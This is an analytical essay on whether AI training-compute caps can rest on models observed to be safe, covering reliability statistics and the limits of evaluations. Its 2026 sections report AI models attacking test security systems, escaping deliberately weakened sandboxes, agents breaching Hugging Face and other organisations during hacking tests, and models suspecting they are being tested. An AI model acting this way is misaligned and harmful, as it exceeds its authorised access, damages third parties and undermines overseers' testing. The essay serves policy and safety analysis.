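Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would set the cap much higher. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting the total compute behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system may run to 10^20 FLOP/s. He equates the speed limit with roughly 100,000 H100 chips. At that speed, 10^27 operations would take about 116 days.

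When Aguirre published the chapter at the end of February 2025, he noted that his cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than any AI system had used so far. The training run for Grok 4, released that July, is the largest known to date at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap was at least twice the size of any run then known. It is also nearly fifty times the estimate for GPT-4, the level at which the institute had asked developers to pause in a letter two years earlier.

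Aguirre's ceiling can be so high because it has a narrower purpose, which is to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that unless a compute limit is quite low, it probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to cause great harm. He would address that danger by other means, such as registration of all runs above 10^25 FLOP and strict liability for developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Under the risk tiers in the *Appendixes* to his essay Keep the Future Human, a developer of such a system needs official approval of a safety plan before training, even below the cap, and must demonstrate bounded risk before release.

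Aguirre relies on licensing for precaution and treats the cap as a backstop in case licensing fails, so he does not need to claim that runs of up to 10^27 FLOP are safe. This is coherent, but it leaves the number with hardly any support. Aguirre says only that a larger or smaller one might prove justified as people learn how capability grows with compute. He also warns, in a footnote, against developing systems first and deciding afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe, which a cap at twice the largest run would allow if licensing were slow to arrive or weak.

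Aguirre's number is also not quite comparable with the others, because he counts the compute used to prepare data and, when a large model is used to teach a small one, the compute used to train the large model. A developer who uses a lot of AI-written data would therefore reach 10^27 sooner by his count than by one that includes only the main training run.

### Two doubtful entries in a later comparison

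*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, has the most convenient overview of these numbers. Its table compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The figures for MIRI and Aguirre match the original proposals, but the table describes Aguirre's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP as the start of a licensing regime. Aguirre ties registration and reporting to that threshold and makes licences depend on capability.

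One secondary source reports that Miotti would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25 FLOP. These limits differ from his 2023 proposal because the source cites a different document, the April 2025 version of *A Narrow Path*, which he wrote with several co-authors. The proposal itself is older than that version, since Aguirre discussed it in his February 2025 chapter. If the source is right, Miotti's position changed a great deal within eighteen months, from forbidding companies to train above 10^24 FLOP at all to letting them apply for permission to train with up to a thousand times as much compute.

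The growth of AI cannot explain the change. The largest known run grew at most 24-fold between the two proposals, so his cap rose at least fortyfold relative to that run, from a twenty-first of its size to at least twice its size. A copy of *Taking control* dated September 2025 still contains the limit of 10^24, but it is more likely the old paper with a new date than a sign that he returned to that limit, because it refers to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as a future event.

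Koopmanschap and Barten's entry for Ananthi Al Ramiah and her co-authors, a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP, is harder to defend. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite as an initial ceiling, above which a run would receive closer scrutiny. Its discussion of thresholds does not adopt the figure as a prohibition. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and may know what the group intended, but the earlier text does not support calling the number a ban.

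Al Ramiah and colleagues write mainly about mechanisms for stopping large runs, such as chips that shut down after a licensed number of operations. These mechanisms would work with a cap at almost any level, but the group's reasons for using compute bear on whether to set the cap at the largest runs observed to be safe. They reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger for a pause, because testers can look only for failures they have thought of. Anyone who takes that view should also hesitate to call a model safe because it passed such tests.

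### How the level affects enforcement

A high cap is easier to enforce, whether or not it is safe. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. The cooling units of a 1,000-chip data centre look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

By MIRI's figure, sixteen chips would take 730 days to reach its cap of 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a hidden facility with a thousand chips would pass the cap in about twelve days and 10^25 FLOP in about four months. It would need about sixteen years to match Grok 4 and thirty-two to reach Aguirre's limit. A cheat could thus break a cap of 10^24 FLOP with a facility that is hard to find, while breaking a cap at the present frontier would require one that satellites would probably notice. Supporters of an anchored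 cap could fairly use this as an argument against MIRI's proposal.

The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide a facility of up to 100,000 chips, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of sixteen chips, the largest it would leave unmonitored, but it decided not to give ease of monitoring much weight. That choice makes sense if the aim is to prevent a superintelligence, because even a cap that everyone obeys is of little use if it allows the dangerous training run.

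### Who anchors to an existing model

The table compares each ceiling with the largest run known when the proposal appeared. The figures for those runs are Epoch AI's estimates, so the ratios are approximate.

| Proposal | Ceiling on training (FLOP) | Main reason given | Largest known run (FLOP) | Ceiling relative to that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None stated; nothing "more powerful than GPT-4" | Nobody is confident of managing the risks | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 1, if "powerful" means compute |
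| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | None stated; to fall over time | Extinction risk; algorithms become more efficient | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | Not defined |
| Miotti, October 2023 | 10^24 | Human-level AI may be near; most AI work needs less | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 1/21 |
| Aguirre, February 2025 | 10^27 | Backstop against superintelligence | At most 5 × 10^26 | At least 2 |
| *A Narrow Path*, version of April 2025, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 | Not given in their comparison | At most 5 × 10^26 | At least 2 |
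| Al Ramiah and colleagues, June 2025 | 10^25, as a figure others cite | Measurable before a run; already used in policy | At most 5 × 10^26 | At least 1/50 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), November 2025 | 10^24 | Danger point unknown; methods will improve before the treaty starts | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1/500 |

Only the pause letter sets the ceiling at the largest existing model, and its signatories did not call that model safe. Miotti also refers to an existing system, ChatGPT, but only to illustrate a number he reached in other ways. Only Miotti, in his 2023 proposal, and MIRI judged the leading models not yet dangerous, and they propose the lowest ceilings. Aguirre sets his ceiling above the frontier and does not defend his number with any claim about the safety of existing models.

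This pattern is awkward for the argument from observed safety. Miotti and MIRI agree with its supporters about existing models but still want a cap below the largest runs, because they expect later developers to get more out of the same compute and want a margin in case the judgement about existing models is wrong. The proposed cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP from 2023 to 2025 while the largest known run grew 24-fold, so the second proposal is far stricter than the first relative to the largest run. Neither Miotti nor MIRI shows that 10^24 FLOP is the right cap or bases the size of the margin on an estimate of risk.

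## Whether any frontier model has been observed to be safe

Premise 3 of the argument for an anchored cap is that models trained with up to C* have been observed to be safe. "Observed to be safe" can mean three things. A model has a clean record if people have used it and no catastrophe has followed. It has a negative test result if testers looked for catastrophic capabilities and found none. It is contained if it has a catastrophic capability but safeguards have so far stopped anyone from causing a catastrophe with it.

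A contained model normally has a clean record too, so a regulator cannot tell from a clean record alone whether a model is harmless or just contained. A finished but unreleased model may have a negative test result but no record.

A cap that applies to every developer needs the negative test result, because the cap lets anyone repeat the reference run without requiring them to copy its safeguards. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, also mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that exists during training. Another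 developer with the same compute and similar methods could sell an equivalent of that helpful-only version to anyone, or publish its parameters.

Supporters of the anchor could reply that regulators should require safeguards as well as cap compute. That would help with developers who obey the rules and keep control of their models. But safety would then depend mainly on the safeguards. If regulators trusted them enough to allow a dangerous model at C*, they would need another reason to forbid a somewhat larger run with the same safeguards. A safeguard requirement also does little once someone has published or stolen the parameters.

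### What a record without catastrophe proves

Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same unknown probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all n trials pass without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is close to 3/n unless n is small. This is the rule of three: if an event does not occur in any of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The bound of roughly 9% given earlier for 33 harmless models comes from the same calculation.

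With five models, the rule gives an upper bound of 60%, and the exact equation gives 45%. So even if all five were harmless, almost half of all such models could be dangerous. Counting a billion conversations instead of five models lowers the bound to three in a billion, which sounds far more reassuring.

Conversations are the wrong unit for a cap, although a supporter of the anchor would prefer to count them. A billion conversations without a catastrophe put an upper limit on the risk per conversation with one model, but the cap permits new runs that will produce other models. Even for the same model, that record gives limited reassurance about continued use. It cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of three catastrophes per billion conversations. At that rate, the next billion would bring three catastrophes on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one. A longer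 clean record has the same limitation, because it cannot rule out at that confidence level that an equally long period ahead will very probably include a catastrophe.

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how to show that the software in aircraft, trains and industrial plants was reliable enough. For airliners, the usual requirement was the one-in-a-billion hourly failure rate mentioned earlier. This is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that such requirements had prompted the 1993 paper.

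They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer knows nothing about this rate in advance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Under this formula, software that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. For an AI model that has run for two years without failure, the formula gives only a 17% chance of ten more.

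Few people would accept 17% for an ordinary chatbot, because they do not start from complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini give a more general formula, which adds two numbers to represent the observer's beliefs before the test. In one of their examples, the observer wants software with an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To end up confident that the software is that reliable, the observer essentially has to believe it is before the test. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a strong belief needs a scientific foundation.

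This is a problem for premise 2, the claim that a cap should rest on evidence from models already trained. If supporters are confident about the reference model mostly because of a theory of what such models can do, its clean record adds little to that confidence. The theory may be sound, but it might also justify a slightly larger run or show that some runs below C* are dangerous.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider a development method that has always worked. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n attempts, the expected probability that the next attempt succeeds is

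(n + 1) / (n + 2).

This is closer to the question of what a cap should permit, because it concerns the next model. After one harmless model, the formula gives a two-thirds chance that the next one is harmless. After 33 harmless models, it gives about 97%, but on the same assumptions the chance that the next 33 are all harmless is only about 51%.

### Why the statistics fit AI models poorly

Even these modest figures rest on unverified assumptions about AI models. One is that the trials are independent, which they are not. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, hoping the programs would fail on different inputs. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. AI developers train on similar data with similar methods, so 33 models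 probably provide less evidence than 33 independent trials. Supporters of the cap can still treat one model as a guide to the next, but they would need to know how similar the two are, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

People also change how they use models. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability is specific to its environment, and that engineers cannot calculate it for one environment from tests in another. When GPT-4 came out, most people typed questions into a chat window. By 2026 many users were giving models access to other software and letting them work alone for long periods. A clean record in the chat window is little evidence that these newer uses are safe. A long record of success can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes'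 downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

The worst harms may depend on very few people. Suppose that only two groups a year have the skill, money and will to attempt a mass-casualty attack with a model's help, and that one attempt in five succeeds. The chance of three years without a successful attack is then 0.8^6, or about 26%. It would not be surprising for an extremely dangerous model to have a clean record for that long, and billions of ordinary conversations in the same years would add almost no evidence that it was safe. Such an attack could also take years to prepare, so a model released last spring has almost no relevant record yet.

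Clean records are better evidence about accidents in everyday use. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation. Many copies of a popular AI model run at once, and 100,000 copies accumulate 5,000 years of operation in about 18 days. If normal use of a widely available model regularly led to disasters, people would know by now.

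### How exposed open and closed models are

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety if people had a real opportunity to cause harm. An open-weight model gives them one, because its developer no longer controls its use and they can train it further to remove its refusals. The developer's continuing control therefore can't explain the model's clean record. But failed attempts to make a weapon with such a model may leave no trace, so nobody can count the attempts. The rule of three can't be applied without that number.

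The developer of a closed model can see how people use it, but the model's safety record also reflects its safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's filters block most biology research tasks and high-risk hacking tasks. Anthropic then uses Opus 5 to answer the biology requests and Opus 4.8 to answer the cybersecurity requests. Fable's public record in the most dangerous areas therefore partly reflects how those other models behave.

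The people with fuller access are the least likely to misuse it. Anthropic vets organisations before giving them direct access to Mythos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI has limited its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. These precautions are sensible, but a clean record among vetted customers cannot show what would happen if anyone could use the model.

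For a cap that applies to everyone, a year of incident-free use of an open-weight model is better evidence than a year of incident-free use of an equally capable closed model. The advantage shrinks when the open-weight model is much weaker, because its record provides no evidence about abilities that only the closed model has.

### Hacking and the record of 2026

The leading models of 2026 do not fit premise 3 well, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is a higher level than High. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was Critical. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, making it the first model OpenAI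 has rated Critical.

A model meets the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also meets that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another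 that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

A model that can break into many critical systems without human help could well contribute decisively to an attack on hospitals or power supplies, so Astra has at least a strong candidate for a catastrophic capability. A defender of the anchor could object that breaking into a browser is far from killing people, and OpenAI does not claim that Astra could cause mass casualties. Even so, nobody can cite Astra as a model in which testers found nothing worrying.

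OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, which makes Astra a contained model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has further layers of protection, including filters and monitoring. However, another developer could repeat the training run without any of these safeguards.

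The same applies to a model's inclinations. OpenAI gave models a hacking task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. If OpenAI ran a hundred tests, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Help Net Security reports a similar improvement at Anthropic, which tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted environment that a program is not supposed to leave). Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

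These results are encouraging about what the models tend to do, but they do not show that the models can no longer break out. Developers achieved them partly through training that a rival at C* would not have to repeat. Suspicions of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

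Some models have already gone outside the limits of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the incident as a sign of growing risk. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its 5.1 system card cites incident disclosures of this kind as the reason it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

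Neither company's incidents amounted to a catastrophe, so the models involved still count as safe in the strict sense. But a regulator who looked only for catastrophes would miss useful evidence, because near misses are far more common and can reveal that a protection does not work before a disaster happens. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, and it believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the incident illustrates what similar models may do when a developer runs them without those safeguards.

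### Weapons and automated research

The findings on biological and chemical weapons are more favourable to premise 3, although how favourable depends on which of Anthropic's two thresholds is used. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit its ability to replace scarce experts.

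Opus 5.5 has a negative test result only if new weapons alone count as catastrophic. If helping someone with basic technical training make a known weapon also counts, Opus 5.5 is a contained model because of Anthropic's biological safeguards. This lower threshold, CB-1, is uncomfortably close to the weapons example of a catastrophic capability given at the outset. It seems the right threshold for a cap that binds every developer, since there are many more people with basic technical training than teams able to invent a weapon.

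Anthropic also held its judgement that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold "with some uncertainty". In its card for an earlier model, *Claude Fable 5*, it called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for previous models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to this threshold, which covers new biological and chemical weapons, so negative results from before and after the change may not mean quite the same thing.

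Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic depends on tests that need a great deal of human work, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, points out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from one such exercise with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how new its ideas were.

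Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind. If testers do not say in advance what would count as dangerous, they can accept each slightly higher score as a small change, and the last model in the series becomes the reference model for the cap by default.

Automated AI research, the other catastrophic capability discussed at the outset, is even harder to judge. Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its research staff and sees no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This does not settle the matter, because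 the estimate is for an unreleased model that he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Al Ramiah and colleagues object that testers using such tests can look only for failures they have thought of, and this objection applies to all these results. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes a joint statement by US agencies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and a call from large technology firms to switch rapidly to new forms of encryption. Mowshowitz was still waiting for the situation to become clearer, but warned readers to expect AI to gain abilities they had not considered.

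MIRI's judgement that the leading models are not yet dangerous is compatible with most of this. MIRI made it ten months before OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, and its main fear is superintelligence. Someone who wants a cap only to prevent superintelligence can still accept Astra as safe in that sense, but a cap at Astra's scale would let every developer train a model with Critical hacking ability.

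### The candidates for the reference run

An anchored cap requires a model that is safe in the right sense and a reliable figure for its training compute. The table shows both for the main candidates, using the earlier compute figures.

| Candidate | Sense in which it is safe | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Clean record since 2023, supported by experience with stronger models | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's low-precision estimate |
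| Llama 3.1 405B | Clean record since 2024 as an open-weight model | 3.8 × 10^25 | Stated by Meta |
| Grok 4 | Clean record since 2025 as a closed model | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from xAI's public statements |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Negative test result for new weapons; contained for known ones | Not publicly known | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Contained for hacking | Not publicly known | None |

GPT-4 has the best safety evidence, partly because it is the oldest and partly because people have since used many stronger models, including open-weight ones such as DeepSeek-V3. If these have not caused a catastrophe, GPT-4 is unlikely to cause one either. The most capable model at any time lacks this kind of evidence, which is a reason to put the reference run somewhat behind the frontier. However, the evidence for GPT-4 may not apply to a new run of the same size, because the new run would use better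 methods.

Llama 3.1 405B used the most training compute of the open-weight models in the earlier table, and Meta, its developer, has stated the amount. Since July 2024, anyone with enough hardware has been able to use and modify it without needing Meta's permission. This record is not equivalent to a test that found no danger, but it is more relevant to a cap that binds everyone than the record of a closed model, whose good behaviour may depend on its developer. Few people have the hardware to run so large a model, though, so it has probably been used and modified less than its open availability suggests.

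Grok 4 is the natural choice for a cap based on the largest run with a public compute estimate. It has a clean record of well over a year, during which xAI controlled access. MIRI's judgement of November 2025 presumably covers it, but that is an outside group's opinion rather than the result of a test for catastrophic capabilities. The compute figure is also uncertain. If Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, a cap at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would allow runs twice as large as any observed. A regulator who takes premise 2 seriously should use the low end of the plausible range for Grok 4's compute.

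Closed models from late 2026 have been tested most thoroughly, and those tests are the reason to doubt that they are safe. Three outside groups, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. But even if the verdict on a model were favourable, a regulator would need to know its training compute to set a cap. The account of training in Anthropic's 5.1 system card covers data sources, the web crawler, the purpose of post-training and the June 2026 knowledge cutoff, but not compute. OpenAI's September announcement of Astra doesn't give a compute figure either.

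Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has shared how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, so it helps track progress, but outsiders cannot use it to work out the number of training operations without knowing much about the model and its data.

A government that demanded the missing figure would have to verify it. If the cap will equal the compute of the reference run, a developer who wants room for larger runs has a reason to overstate that compute, for instance by counting experiments or the generation of training data. Regulators would also need to know which version of the model they are judging. According to Mowshowitz, the early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. Evaluating only the released version could therefore miss abilities that the same training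 effort had already produced.

Of the five candidates, only Llama 3.1 405B has both a compute figure from its developer and a safety record that does not depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A cap based on it would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirteenth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. That is well below the frontier, so negotiators would have to persuade the leading developers to do far smaller training runs than they do now.

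## How far evaluations can show that a capability is absent

The more often tests miss catastrophic capabilities, the weaker the evidence a negative result provides that a reference model lacks them. There is no reliable estimate of how often this happens, and work from 2025 and 2026 gives several reasons to think the rate may be high.

### How testers build and run an evaluation

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes how someone could cause a disaster and which steps would be hardest. They can't let an AI model carry out the disaster, so they write a proxy task that requires the same skill as one of the hard steps. They also choose a score that would count as worrying, often by giving the task to human experts. Then they run the AI model on the task with suitable prompts and tools, score its work and decide whether it has the capability.

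OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows these steps for biology. OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment failed, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. For one test, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and added realistic mistakes for the model to find. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score of twelve experts who took the same test, and Astra scored 48.4%.

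Marking also takes judgement. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, and a raw score doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance. On a test of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher score, but a tester who used the raw score would have recorded a negative result.

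Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why a model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given the wrong prompt, too few tools or too little time. Test results therefore give a lower bound on a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. OpenAI likewise calls its results for Astra a lower bound, and lists further prompting, fine-tuning and longer runs as ways to get more out of the model.

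On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. Researchers on the Naptime project then let the same model use tools and reason step by step, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them given several.

### What a negative result is worth

Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model has a certain capability, and let d be the detection rate, the chance that the test reveals the capability if the model has it. Assume for simplicity that the test never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the capability despite a negative result is

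p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The numerator is the chance that the model has the capability and the test misses it. The denominator adds the chance that the model lacks the capability, which gives the total chance of a negative result.

| Detection rate | Probability after a negative result, if it was 10% before | If it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 44% |

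If there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test that catches the capability 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, compared with about 8% if the test catches it only 20% of the time. The starting probability matters just as much, and it should be higher for the most capable models than for older ones because dangerous abilities have been growing.

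Several tests are better than one, provided they do not fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability, and each test would catch it half of the time. If three independent tests find nothing, that chance falls to about 1.4%. But if all three would miss the capability for the same reason, such as nobody having found the right way to prompt the model, the second and third tests add nothing, and the chance stays at about 5%, where the first test left it.

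To measure the detection rate, testers would have to test models known to have the capability and count the misses. If they found the capability in all of 29 such models, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 90%, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. But models known to have a catastrophic capability are scarce. Researchers can train harmless stand-ins that hide an ordinary skill, but they have to assume that a real dangerous ability would be about as easy to find. Testers can also retest old models with newer methods to see how much the first tests missed. The GPT-4 Turbo result is a single example, and a systematic collection of such results would be more useful than another test of the latest model.

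Until such evidence exists, people will choose d according to how much they trust the testers. Two people who read the same report, one assuming 80% and the other 20%, can reach estimates that differ by nearly a factor of four.

### Weak elicitation and short testing windows

Two groups of testers got different results when they assessed Astra's hacking ability. The security company Irregular gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the expert-led tests that produced the browser and operating-system attacks described earlier, OpenAI let Astra work without guidance, at its highest effort setting and with up to 64 helper agents. The browser attack took 29 hours on a version that lacked some of the usual protections and another 12 hours on the official release. The operating-system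 attack took up to 12 hours. The targets differed, so better elicitation may not fully explain the different results. Still, a regulator who had read only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that Astra couldn't successfully attack hardened systems.

The number of tokens a model may use also affects its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models larger token budgets and repeated attempts at tasks in hacking, mathematics and other fields. Larger budgets improved scores substantially, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets than older ones did. A test with a fixed budget can therefore underestimate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last, which is a problem if the test is meant to certify the largest model so far.

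Giving a model more tokens does not always improve its score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. In a test of defensive security work, however, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. Both studies took finished runs and worked out which would have succeeded under a lower limit. This compares budgets fairly, but it can't show what a model would have done with more tokens than it had in the original run.

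Evaluation results depend heavily on the set-up, so *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation as a claim about "a testing configuration". To use a negative result in setting a cap, a regulator would need to know the budget, tools, number of attempts and model version.

Good elicitation takes time, and outside testers often get little. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one of its standard measurements usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first adjust prompts and tools on a small set of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether it cheated or ran out of tokens. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two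 of those days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran out of time for some of its planned tests of whether people can monitor Astra while it works on longer tasks.

AI companies could remove some of these limits by embedding outside evaluators and giving them continuing access to models during and after training. The evaluators could then test several versions of a model, see its full reasoning and repeat an experiment that gave an odd result. This should raise the detection rate, but the work on Astra only illustrates the problem and doesn't measure how many more capabilities embedded evaluators would find. The evaluators would also still have to decide when to stop looking.

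*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that testers stop once they have put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would. The paper concedes that there is always another way to raise a model's score and that the right amount of effort is an open question. Barnett and Thiergart think such a standard could work in principle against misuse, because testers have to find only what human attackers could find. The standard does not work for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since the model might use abilities that no human has brought out.

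Capping training compute at the largest run observed to be safe makes it harder for testers to match what an attacker could get a model to do. Testers of a closed model normally have an advantage over outsiders because they can use versions without refusals and train the model further. A second developer that trains its own model with the same compute can do both, with more time and possibly better engineers. The testers of the original model would therefore have to match the best developer that the cap allows to repeat the run.

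### Worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI came closest to this standard before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. The trained models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology.

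OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model did not reach High in either field, even after training with OpenAI's best methods. This is much stronger evidence than a test of the model as released, because the testers did what an attacker would do, probably with better tools than most attackers have, and published the comparison.

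The result is limited as evidence that a capability is absent. It covers only two fields. The comparison with o3 depends on the judgement that o3 was below High, which also came from evaluations. OpenAI both ran the training and judged the outcome, and the experiment could not include methods invented later.

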